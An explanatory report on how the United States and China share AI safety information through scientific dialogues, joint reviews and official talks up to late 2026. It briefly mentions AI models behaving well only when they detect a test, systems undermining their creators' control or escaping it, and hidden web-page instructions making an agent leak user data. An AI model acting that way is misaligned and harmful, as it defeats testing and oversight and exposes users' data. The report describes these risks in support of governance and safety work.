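# Sharing AI safety information between rival countries: forums, joint research and secrecy

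## Who meets, in what kinds of forum, and what they exchange

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and both governments treat the technology as a source of military and economic strength. Scientists, company staff and officials from the two countries meet to discuss its dangers, including models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and models that might escape their operators' control.

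These conversations are awkward because a danger found in one country's AI may threaten its rival too, yet telling the rival may help it compete. Suppose an American company finds that a common training method also teaches models to behave well only when they detect a test. A Chinese company using the same method probably has the same problem and may not know it. A warning precise enough to help would describe the training method and the test that exposed the fault, but the Chinese company might also use both to build better models.

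Safety work has had this side effect before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite it as a safety technique that also improved performance, a gain they call a capability externality. (Two of the paper's authors work at the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation that convenes US–Chinese dialogues, so they have some stake in the answer.)

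### Companies, universities and testing bodies

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced models, whatever its official title. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on how the two governments handle frontier AI. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to stop a release.

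Other American agencies test AI models in secret. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to learn whether they could help someone obtain a nuclear or radiological weapon. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified benchmark for skill at cyber-attacks, which the security agencies lead, working with CAISI. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, again voluntarily.

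China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's "self-described counterpart" to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and, as Asia Society notes, does no testing itself, though some of its members do. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body with direct government ties, has invited Chinese companies to register for its first batch of safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Another member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing. Concordia AI also runs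 independent safety evaluations and launched the second version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

Some of these bodies would be difficult partners for an American agency. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another member of the network, has since 2025 been on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. The Chinese testers also seem to have weaker ties to AI companies and the security services than CAISI does. Asia Society finds no sign that they work inside Chinese AI companies to the degree that CAISI works with American ones, or that they can test models under classified conditions.

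In both countries, few people have both the expertise to test a model and the authority to commit their government. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and argues that it may hold up talks sooner than mistrust does. The argument rests largely on mandates and organisation charts, which show who could block an agreement more reliably than who would. The gap still helps explain why the two countries hold several kinds of meeting at once.

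### Three tracks

Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments, and Track II means unofficial talks among people who speak for themselves and not for their governments. Joseph Montville, a US State Department employee, coined the terms in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article, "Foreign Policy According to Freud". He thought that public expectations at home held leaders to hard positions, and that private citizens could explore solutions that officials could not be seen to consider, but he did not think unofficial talks could replace official ones. Analysts later added Track 1.5, for unofficial talks in which some government officials take part.

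All three tracks are in use for AI. On Track I, the Chinese and US governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 met for the third time on 25 August 2026, in Beijing. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and American participants including the Asia Society. AI was one agenda item, alongside political trust and trade.

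On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum held a Track II meeting with Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how each country regulates frontier AI. This account comes from China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay by Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate. Longer-running Track II series include the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which gather senior scientists, and a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that began in 2019.

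The term "Track II" fits the American participants better than the Chinese ones. An American professor at a Track II meeting usually has no official role, but a Chinese scholar may well have one. For example, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, one of the senior figures behind CnAISDA, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. According to China Focus, Western researchers cannot easily tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. For Americans who want to learn what Beijing thinks, however, these official ties are an attraction.

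Bucknall and colleagues use the term cooperation to cover both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, while in collaboration they pursue a shared goal jointly. The researchers' example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions for AI without any joint effort to carry them out. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British safety institutes.

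Rival countries can coordinate with almost no technical disclosure. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government could act on the agreement without showing the other anything, though neither could easily check that the other was acting on it. Joint testing requires more disclosure, because two teams testing a model together have to show each other at least their tests.

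### Four kinds of information

The information exchanged in these forums can be a warning, a shared concept, a method, or a result about a particular model. Each type carries different risks when shared.

A warning tells someone that a system has failed or could be abused. Many warnings are public. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that hidden instructions in a web page could make OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, leak its user's data. A guidance document from the Ministry of State Security followed a week later, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Americans could read both. A private warning between governments, by contrast, can reveal what the sender has noticed and how. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs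 csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

Sharing concepts and definitions reveals much less. In August 2024, Brookings and Tsinghua published a glossary from their dialogue that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a larger effort. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes advice from a panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Asia Society argues that such work matters because delegations may understand "AI safety" differently. If one takes it to mean cyber defence and the other takes it to mean access to models for evaluation, they will talk past each other, and American officials may see a Chinese request for access as an attempt to get at American technology.

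Methods are ways of testing a model, making it safer or keeping it secure. The standard precedent for sharing them comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised detonation. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this was possible because both sides plainly gained from fewer accidents, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising secrets about the weapons. Few AI methods can be explained so easily without revealing sensitive information. For example, a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen has questions and a marking scheme that contain some of what a weapon-maker would want to know.

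The last kind, results about particular models, comes closest to intelligence about a competitor. Chinese bodies publish some of these results. AI Safety in China reports that one state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber-attacks. American government results have become harder to obtain. The benchmark under the June 2026 order is secret because its thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations, and in the same month officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation reports while the government implemented the order.

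### How much scientists already work together

Most contact between American and Chinese AI researchers comes from writing papers together, outside any dialogue. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted 9,660 joint papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. The next most productive pair, the United States and Britain, produced 3,560.

By then the growth had nearly stopped. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a later edition of Stanford's index, which put the rise from 2020 to 2021 at 2.1%, the smallest since 2010. The same study finds that international collaboration in machine learning fell as a share of the field's output between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to fewer joint Chinese–American papers. From an analysis of 1.4 million publications, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe 2017 to 2021 as a period of peak collaboration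 and 2022 to 2025 as one of "strategic bifurcation". According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), their study found that joint US–Chinese AI work peaked in 2019.

A much wider dataset peaks in the same year. For ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute used more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists; in the latest data, which run to 2024, the figure is slightly more than one in four. China's total output grew enormously over the period, which could hide a decline in joint work or exaggerate one, depending on what one divides by. ASPI therefore computes a "collaboration intensity":

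I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R_A × R_B)

Here C(A,B) is the weighted number of papers that countries A and B wrote together, and R_A and R_B are their total research outputs. On this measure, US–Chinese collaboration is gradually falling back to its 2005 level. ASPI attributes the decline to American policy, above all the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ended up prosecuting mainly academics. The timing fits, but the pandemic closed borders only months after the 2019 peak, so it is impossible to separate the two causes from the dates alone.

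Even so, the United States is still China's largest research partner in ASPI's data, and as late as January 2025 The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) described research partnerships between the two countries as thriving. Some researchers are more pessimistic. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that there are very few collaborations, if any, and that colleagues wonder whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Publication counts suggest that some collaborations remain, but a paper that appears in 2024 may come from a partnership formed years earlier.

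In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, published a handbook that appeared to bar every institution under US sanctions, including dozens of Chinese ones. The organisers reversed this after four days and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The China Association for Science and Technology had responded by deciding not to count papers at that year's conference as achievements when it assessed its scientists, and it kept to that decision after the reversal.

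There is less evidence on AI safety research than on the wider field. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has remained the largest since, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Their series ends just as the wider field was splitting, so it is too short to establish whether safety research has split too.

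ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 AI safety papers with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with a Chinese author, or 12%. The Chinese number grew by 365% over the period and the American one by 66%, so an American safety researcher who ignores Chinese work now misses much more than in 2019. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that these figures are estimates from a machine-learning classifier that uses a very broad definition of safety. They omit work published only in Chinese, so they probably understate the Chinese share.

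Given these figures, Li's claim in China Focus that US–Chinese research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" under the second Trump administration needs some care. Li cites dialogues, consensus statements and the glossary, and such efforts have multiplied, but ordinary joint papers have become a smaller share of AI papers overall. Organised meetings may be partly making up for the informal contact that scientists used to have.

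Nearly all the evidence on rivals sharing AI safety information concerns the United States and China. Russia appears in it mainly through Soviet precedents, such as the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams worked together on ways to verify nuclear arms agreements. Russia's ordinary scientific links with the two countries are modest. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) lists it near the bottom of the top ten non-EU partners of both, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranks it 22nd among China's partners in critical technologies. The United States and China are unusual in having both a large body of joint research and competing companies near the frontier of AI. Rivals with little joint research would have fewer personal ties to build on, and if one were far behind the other, the leader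 would have less to learn from an exchange.

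## The case for unofficial exchange among scientists

Supporters of unofficial exchange argue that scientists can agree on technical facts before their governments have positions to defend. For example, laboratories in Shanghai and San Francisco are equally able to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers of such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) add that technical problems tend to have clearer right answers than political ones, so working on them gets people from hostile countries used to cooperating. Chinese scientists did act before their government. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

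Scientists can also speculate without binding anyone. If an American official asked what China would want in return for advance notice of dangerous models, Chinese officials would probably take the question as an opening bid. A professor can ask the same question and drop the matter if the answer is discouraging.

Supporters also hope each side will learn that the other is worried. Suppose companies in both countries would accept slower releases to test their models properly, but each side expects the other to race ahead. Both then skip the tests, although neither wanted to. A joint public statement by scientists from both countries could weaken that expectation. Because the statement is public, each side also knows that the other has seen it, which Guest and colleagues call common knowledge.

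That argument assumes that the two sides fear similar things. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that they often do not. He writes that Chinese companies and policymakers think rapidly self-improving AI is still a long way off, and that the policymakers worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan and social unrest. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, President Xi Jinping has now spoken publicly about losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, but it is unclear whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. A joint statement is therefore good evidence of its signatories' fears but much weaker evidence of their governments' fears.

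In a 2025 speech in Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, proposed that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone (Yicai Global, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). This arrangement would require less trust because nobody would have to enter a rival's laboratory, but someone would still have to decide which results were safe to share.

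### How organisers build a dialogue

Guest and colleagues based their advice on similar earlier meetings, manuals on Track II diplomacy, and their own judgement. Their main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms. The advice is educated guesswork, because nobody has run the same dialogue in two different ways to compare them, and the three researchers say they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. One of them, Fynn Heide, also had a stake in the idea. He was the press contact for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, he later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs them.

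A funder's reputation can discredit a meeting before it starts. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as sympathetic to communism. Guest and colleagues recommend seeking money from foundations with no strong party ties and no reputation for being either hawkish or soft towards the countries involved. These criteria probably exclude some of the donors who care most about the subject.

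They suggest meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, so that neither side has the symbolic advantage of hosting. Participants must be able to get visas, which some would-be Pugwash participants could not, and the place should offer shared meals and excursions, because people come to trust each other outside the formal sessions. However, a neutral city may be far from the officials the scientists hope to persuade. IDAIS has never met in the United States, but it has met twice in China, and both times the participants then met senior Chinese officials.

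Organisers should look for people who follow the meeting's rules, think beyond official positions and are well connected to the institutions they hope to influence. They should also mix people with different views of the other country, so that outsiders cannot dismiss the group as all doves. Selecting for a constructive attitude improves the conversation but makes agreement less surprising. After the second IDAIS meeting, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reported "remarkable agreement" about safety, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, but people who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk from AI are more likely than their colleagues to believe in it.

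The organisers of a recurring dialogue have to decide how many participants to replace each time. Newcomers widen the network and bring new expertise, while regulars know the norms and trust each other more. Guest and colleagues do not recommend a particular balance, but they advise making sure participants understand how little influence some of the others have at home. Otherwise, a scientist who argues for caution will look dishonest if their employer releases a risky model a month later.

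People from third countries make the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, and they make it easier for American participants to answer the charge of consorting with an adversary. But a larger group finds it harder to agree, and the most obvious guests may favour the American side. Guest and colleagues found that the ten countries that produced the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear American allies. Organisers could invite people from neutral countries or from China's partners, but then fewer participants might know the subject well.

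Most such meetings use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule lets people speak freely, and it stops a sensible proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it. But it also prevents outsiders from holding speakers to account, so Guest and colleagues would not automatically extend it to talks between governments.

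Guest and colleagues are less sure about hiding the names of those who attend. Secrecy protects people whose careers might suffer if their attendance were known. President Lyndon Johnson's administration, for example, avoided Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. But anonymous participants earn no public credit, and a statement from unnamed experts carries little weight. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where scientists discussed the hazards of genetic engineering, invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought that this kept the conference from looking like a secretive group imposing its conclusions on everyone else. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers name only the participants who gain from publicity and admit that they are withholding the other names. They do not think organisers could or should hide the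 names from governments.

Some AI safety terms have different shades of meaning in English and Chinese, which causes trouble even among fluent speakers. Interpreters slow the conversation down, and inviting only people with excellent English excludes some good scientists. A shared glossary avoids both problems, though experts have to spend time writing it. The work may also be useful in itself, since a joint glossary of nuclear security terms seems to have helped American and Chinese specialists cooperate in that field. Brookings and Tsinghua have published an AI glossary, but there is more to do. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University still listed terminology among the subjects the two countries should discuss, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

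During a meeting, the chair can supply facts, point out when people are talking past each other, and describe what is happening in the room. Guest and colleagues cite an example from Peter Jones, a veteran of Track II diplomacy. Two groups he worked with each believed that their own side's politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each expected the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. If talks stall anyway, a working group of people with something in common may get further. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might agree where a larger Indian–Pakistani group could not. The other participants then have to accept a text they did not write.

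The last decision is whether to publish a readout, a public summary of what the participants concluded. A readout creates the common knowledge described above and can point governments and funders to specific next steps, but it attracts less attention if the participants' names are secret. It can also record disagreement. Tsinghua CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026) summarises four rounds of talks between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, which a Swiss-based mediation organisation co-hosted. The experts first sorted the risks of military AI into types and later worked through scenarios. The readout records that the two sides differed on some priorities, which makes its claim that they agreed on the urgency of the risks easier to believe.

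### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series of this kind began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its four convenors were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. Most of their requests concerned domestic regulation. They asked governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, and they asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They also wanted "red lines" that would force the immediate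 shutdown of any system that crossed them, but they did not say where the lines should be.

The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, set five red lines for AI. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyber-attacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or inclination to do any of these things. The signatories wanted countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. They included the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research, but nobody from a leading American AI company.

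On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. This is the organisers' own account of a private meeting, and officials are often polite about proposals they do not intend to carry out.

At its meeting in Venice in September 2024, the group turned to enforcement. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) describes three proposals from the group's statement. Countries' AI safety authorities should agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", or warning signs that would trigger a response. Before releasing a model above a set level of capability, developers should have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence,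 that the system is safe. Researchers should also find ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI. On the second day, according to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the scientists presented the statement to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, complained that the statement was vague about the risks themselves, despite its detail on remedies.

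The fourth statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, partly answered that complaint. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* observes that earlier texts had mostly placed the danger in the future. This one said, with examples, that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. It called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. A researcher from Anthropic and two staff members of CAICT, the Chinese government-linked testing body, signed it.

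The latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, and its statement is quite different. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that within a year people with minimal resources would be able to carry out some cyber-attacks that previously only states could, and that biological misuse would follow. The signatories asked states, above all the United States and China, to recognise this as a common threat. They wanted leading countries to share indicators of AI-enabled attacks and require screening of DNA orders, and each country to develop its own ability to test models. They also asked for tests before release, with thresholds set in a legal agreement and not only in voluntary promises.

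The London statement does not mention red lines, audits tied to market access, or spending a third of research budgets on safety. It mentions loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, only as a risk the world should prepare for. The scientists may have been responding to the rapid growth in AI models' cyber abilities. But the new requests are also easier for rivals to accept, because terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, and a country can build its own testing body without letting in a foreign auditor.

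### Whom the Chinese participants speak for

Sceptics object that the Chinese participants tend to have closer official ties than the Western ones. Guest and colleagues agree, and they expect these ties to limit what Chinese participants can say and to affect how others interpret it. They would still include them, because the Pugwash conferences went on even though Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did.

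Pugwash shows that a lopsided dialogue can last, but not that Soviet scientists spoke freely. Guest and colleagues cite historians of Pugwash who concluded that participants could not give up their national loyalties, although the ideal of a single scientific community helped preserve some goodwill when relations between the blocs were at their worst.

How much a Chinese researcher's political ties matter depends on what others want from the meeting. The ties make little difference if the researcher describes a way that models deceive their testers, because an American can try to reproduce it, but they matter a great deal if the researcher says that Chinese leaders are anxious about AI, because nobody can check. Political ties can also make a signature more informative, since two employees of a government-linked body would probably not have signed the Shanghai statement if they had expected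 to get into trouble for it at home.

### The Singapore Consensus

Governments can also host scientists without using them as negotiators. Singapore did so in April 2025 and again on 18–19 May 2026, when researchers met to agree on which safety problems most need work. The resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and five of the 14 members of its steering committee come from Chinese institutions. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, and people from CAICT and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The list includes nobody from CAISI, the American testing body. Everyone took part as an individual, so no company or agency is committed to anything.

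The contributors started from the 2025 text, which a small team had revised to reflect later events. The team's three lead writers work at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. The earlier version sorted research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems once they are in use. The new one adds a fourth area, helping society withstand attacks and failures, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also gives more urgency to models that can tell when someone is testing them, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

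The Singapore Consensus argues that rival countries can share much of what they learn about managing AI's risks with little or no loss of competitive advantage. It describes this research as often an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Its suggestions include common reporting of serious cyber incidents and shared filters that remove weapons-related material from training data. It also treats open-weight models as a shared concern because their risks cross borders and nobody can recall a model after its release.

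Support for this optimism is weaker than the long list of contributors suggests. The document cites Bucknall and colleagues for its claim of mutual interest, and Bucknall is one of its contributors. The contributors also agreed on a list of research questions, which requires a company or government to give up much less than agreeing to share the answers would.

### Joint review of published evidence

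In a second model, scientists from many countries review the published research together and write down what it establishes, with almost no private conversation. They do not need to share secrets, and a sceptical government can check their sources. But a review of public evidence cannot reveal a danger that a company or spy agency has kept secret.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is the main example. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned it. Governments nominate most of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the 2026 edition had the final say over its contents. Britain, China and the European Union are among its backers. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentator's blog post.

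Chinese policy analysts read the report. Concordia AI noted that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it in a May 2026 essay arguing that the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. The essay appeared during President Trump's visit to China.

The United Nations created its own International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and chose the members in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs it, so he now helps lead both reviews. All four founders of IDAIS also sit on the Singapore steering committee and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Where these documents reach the same conclusions, it is partly because the same few people worked on them.

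The UN panel includes people with a different outlook. In September 2026 one member, the Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, argued that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio himself distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree. The first IDAIS statement, which he signed, called AI a possible existential risk within decades. A panel that has to satisfy readers in every UN member state will probably word its findings more carefully, which may make them easier for governments to cite.

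The panel presented its first annual report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* records delegations from 163 countries at the two-day UN meeting, which opened with the presentation. Attendance did not imply endorsement of the panel, and governments differ in how strongly they support the UN's work on AI. An action plan from China's main AI conference in 2025 called for the early launch of the panel and the dialogue, and in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the UN to play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) welcomed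 the Geneva meeting as a "unique moment".

In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The United States took part only at working level. Its speaker, a White House science adviser, talked about economic growth, AI adoption and protecting liberty.

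## The case for narrow talks between governments

Scientists can agree that a model is dangerous, but only governments can make a company report an accident or promise that an army will keep people in charge of its weapons. For that reason, many analysts and former negotiators want official talks between the United States and China. They usually suggest starting with threats that both governments would want to prevent, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a biological weapon. Harder subjects could follow if the first talks went well.

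Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that people anywhere can misuse a model, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen, so neither government can contain the danger alone. When he wrote in May 2026, American models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. He would start the talks with how to test models for extreme risks. For example, the two sides could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault before release. Neither country has settled methods for such tests, so both could learn from the exchange.

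Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, proposed a similar sequence in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. A working group would take one or two subjects, begin with information that governments would lose little by sharing, and move on to real technical cooperation later.

Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons look like the easiest subject to begin with. Neither government wants other countries or armed groups to acquire them, and Asia Society notes that China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, lists misuse in all three fields. Cyber-attacks are harder to discuss. Criminals with AI threaten both countries, but each government also suspects the other's hackers, and an American official who explains how to stop an attack may be revealing defences to a potential attacker. Asia Society includes cyber-security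 among the risks that talks could begin with, but warns that Chinese operations against American infrastructure make the subject particularly sensitive.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips.

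Asia Society gives a different account of the American side. An official from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the delegation, and Asia Society says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". It says the talks did not survive the 2025 change of administration because the US relied on generalist diplomats and White House staff. Both accounts could be true if some American experts attended but the agencies that test models had no responsibility for following up. Either way, an American who wanted to compare tests would probably have found nobody on the Chinese side to compare them with.

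Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The agreement was narrow enough that the two governments did not need a shared definition of "AI safety".

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no matching statement at the time, and in September Kimmel still found few details of what the two sides planned.

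The dialogue then began as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led the AI discussion in New York in September, according to China's state broadcaster, CCTV. Chinese officials called it the first under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent used the meetings to press for a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

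Within days, Xi's state visit to Washington turned this into two public commitments: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and an incident channel. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. President Trump prefers this name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to hypothetical machines that outperform people at everything. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "AI". The White House promised another meeting "by November", while Xinhua said it would be "in November". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

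The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still saw some value in talks that helped both governments understand the risks.

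Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. Singer had recommended something similar in May. However, Bessent was describing his hopes for the dialogue, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

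On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, published just after the summit, noted that the White House had not yet released its own summary.

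The most specific result from Shenzhen was an understanding about military AI, and the only detailed description of it comes from Bessent. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These are different promises. If a general approved an offensive and software then picked every target, that would satisfy the second promise but probably break the first.

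A written text might have settled which one the presidents meant, but VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that clear limits are essential. He expects that without them, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations, even if a person formally makes each decision.

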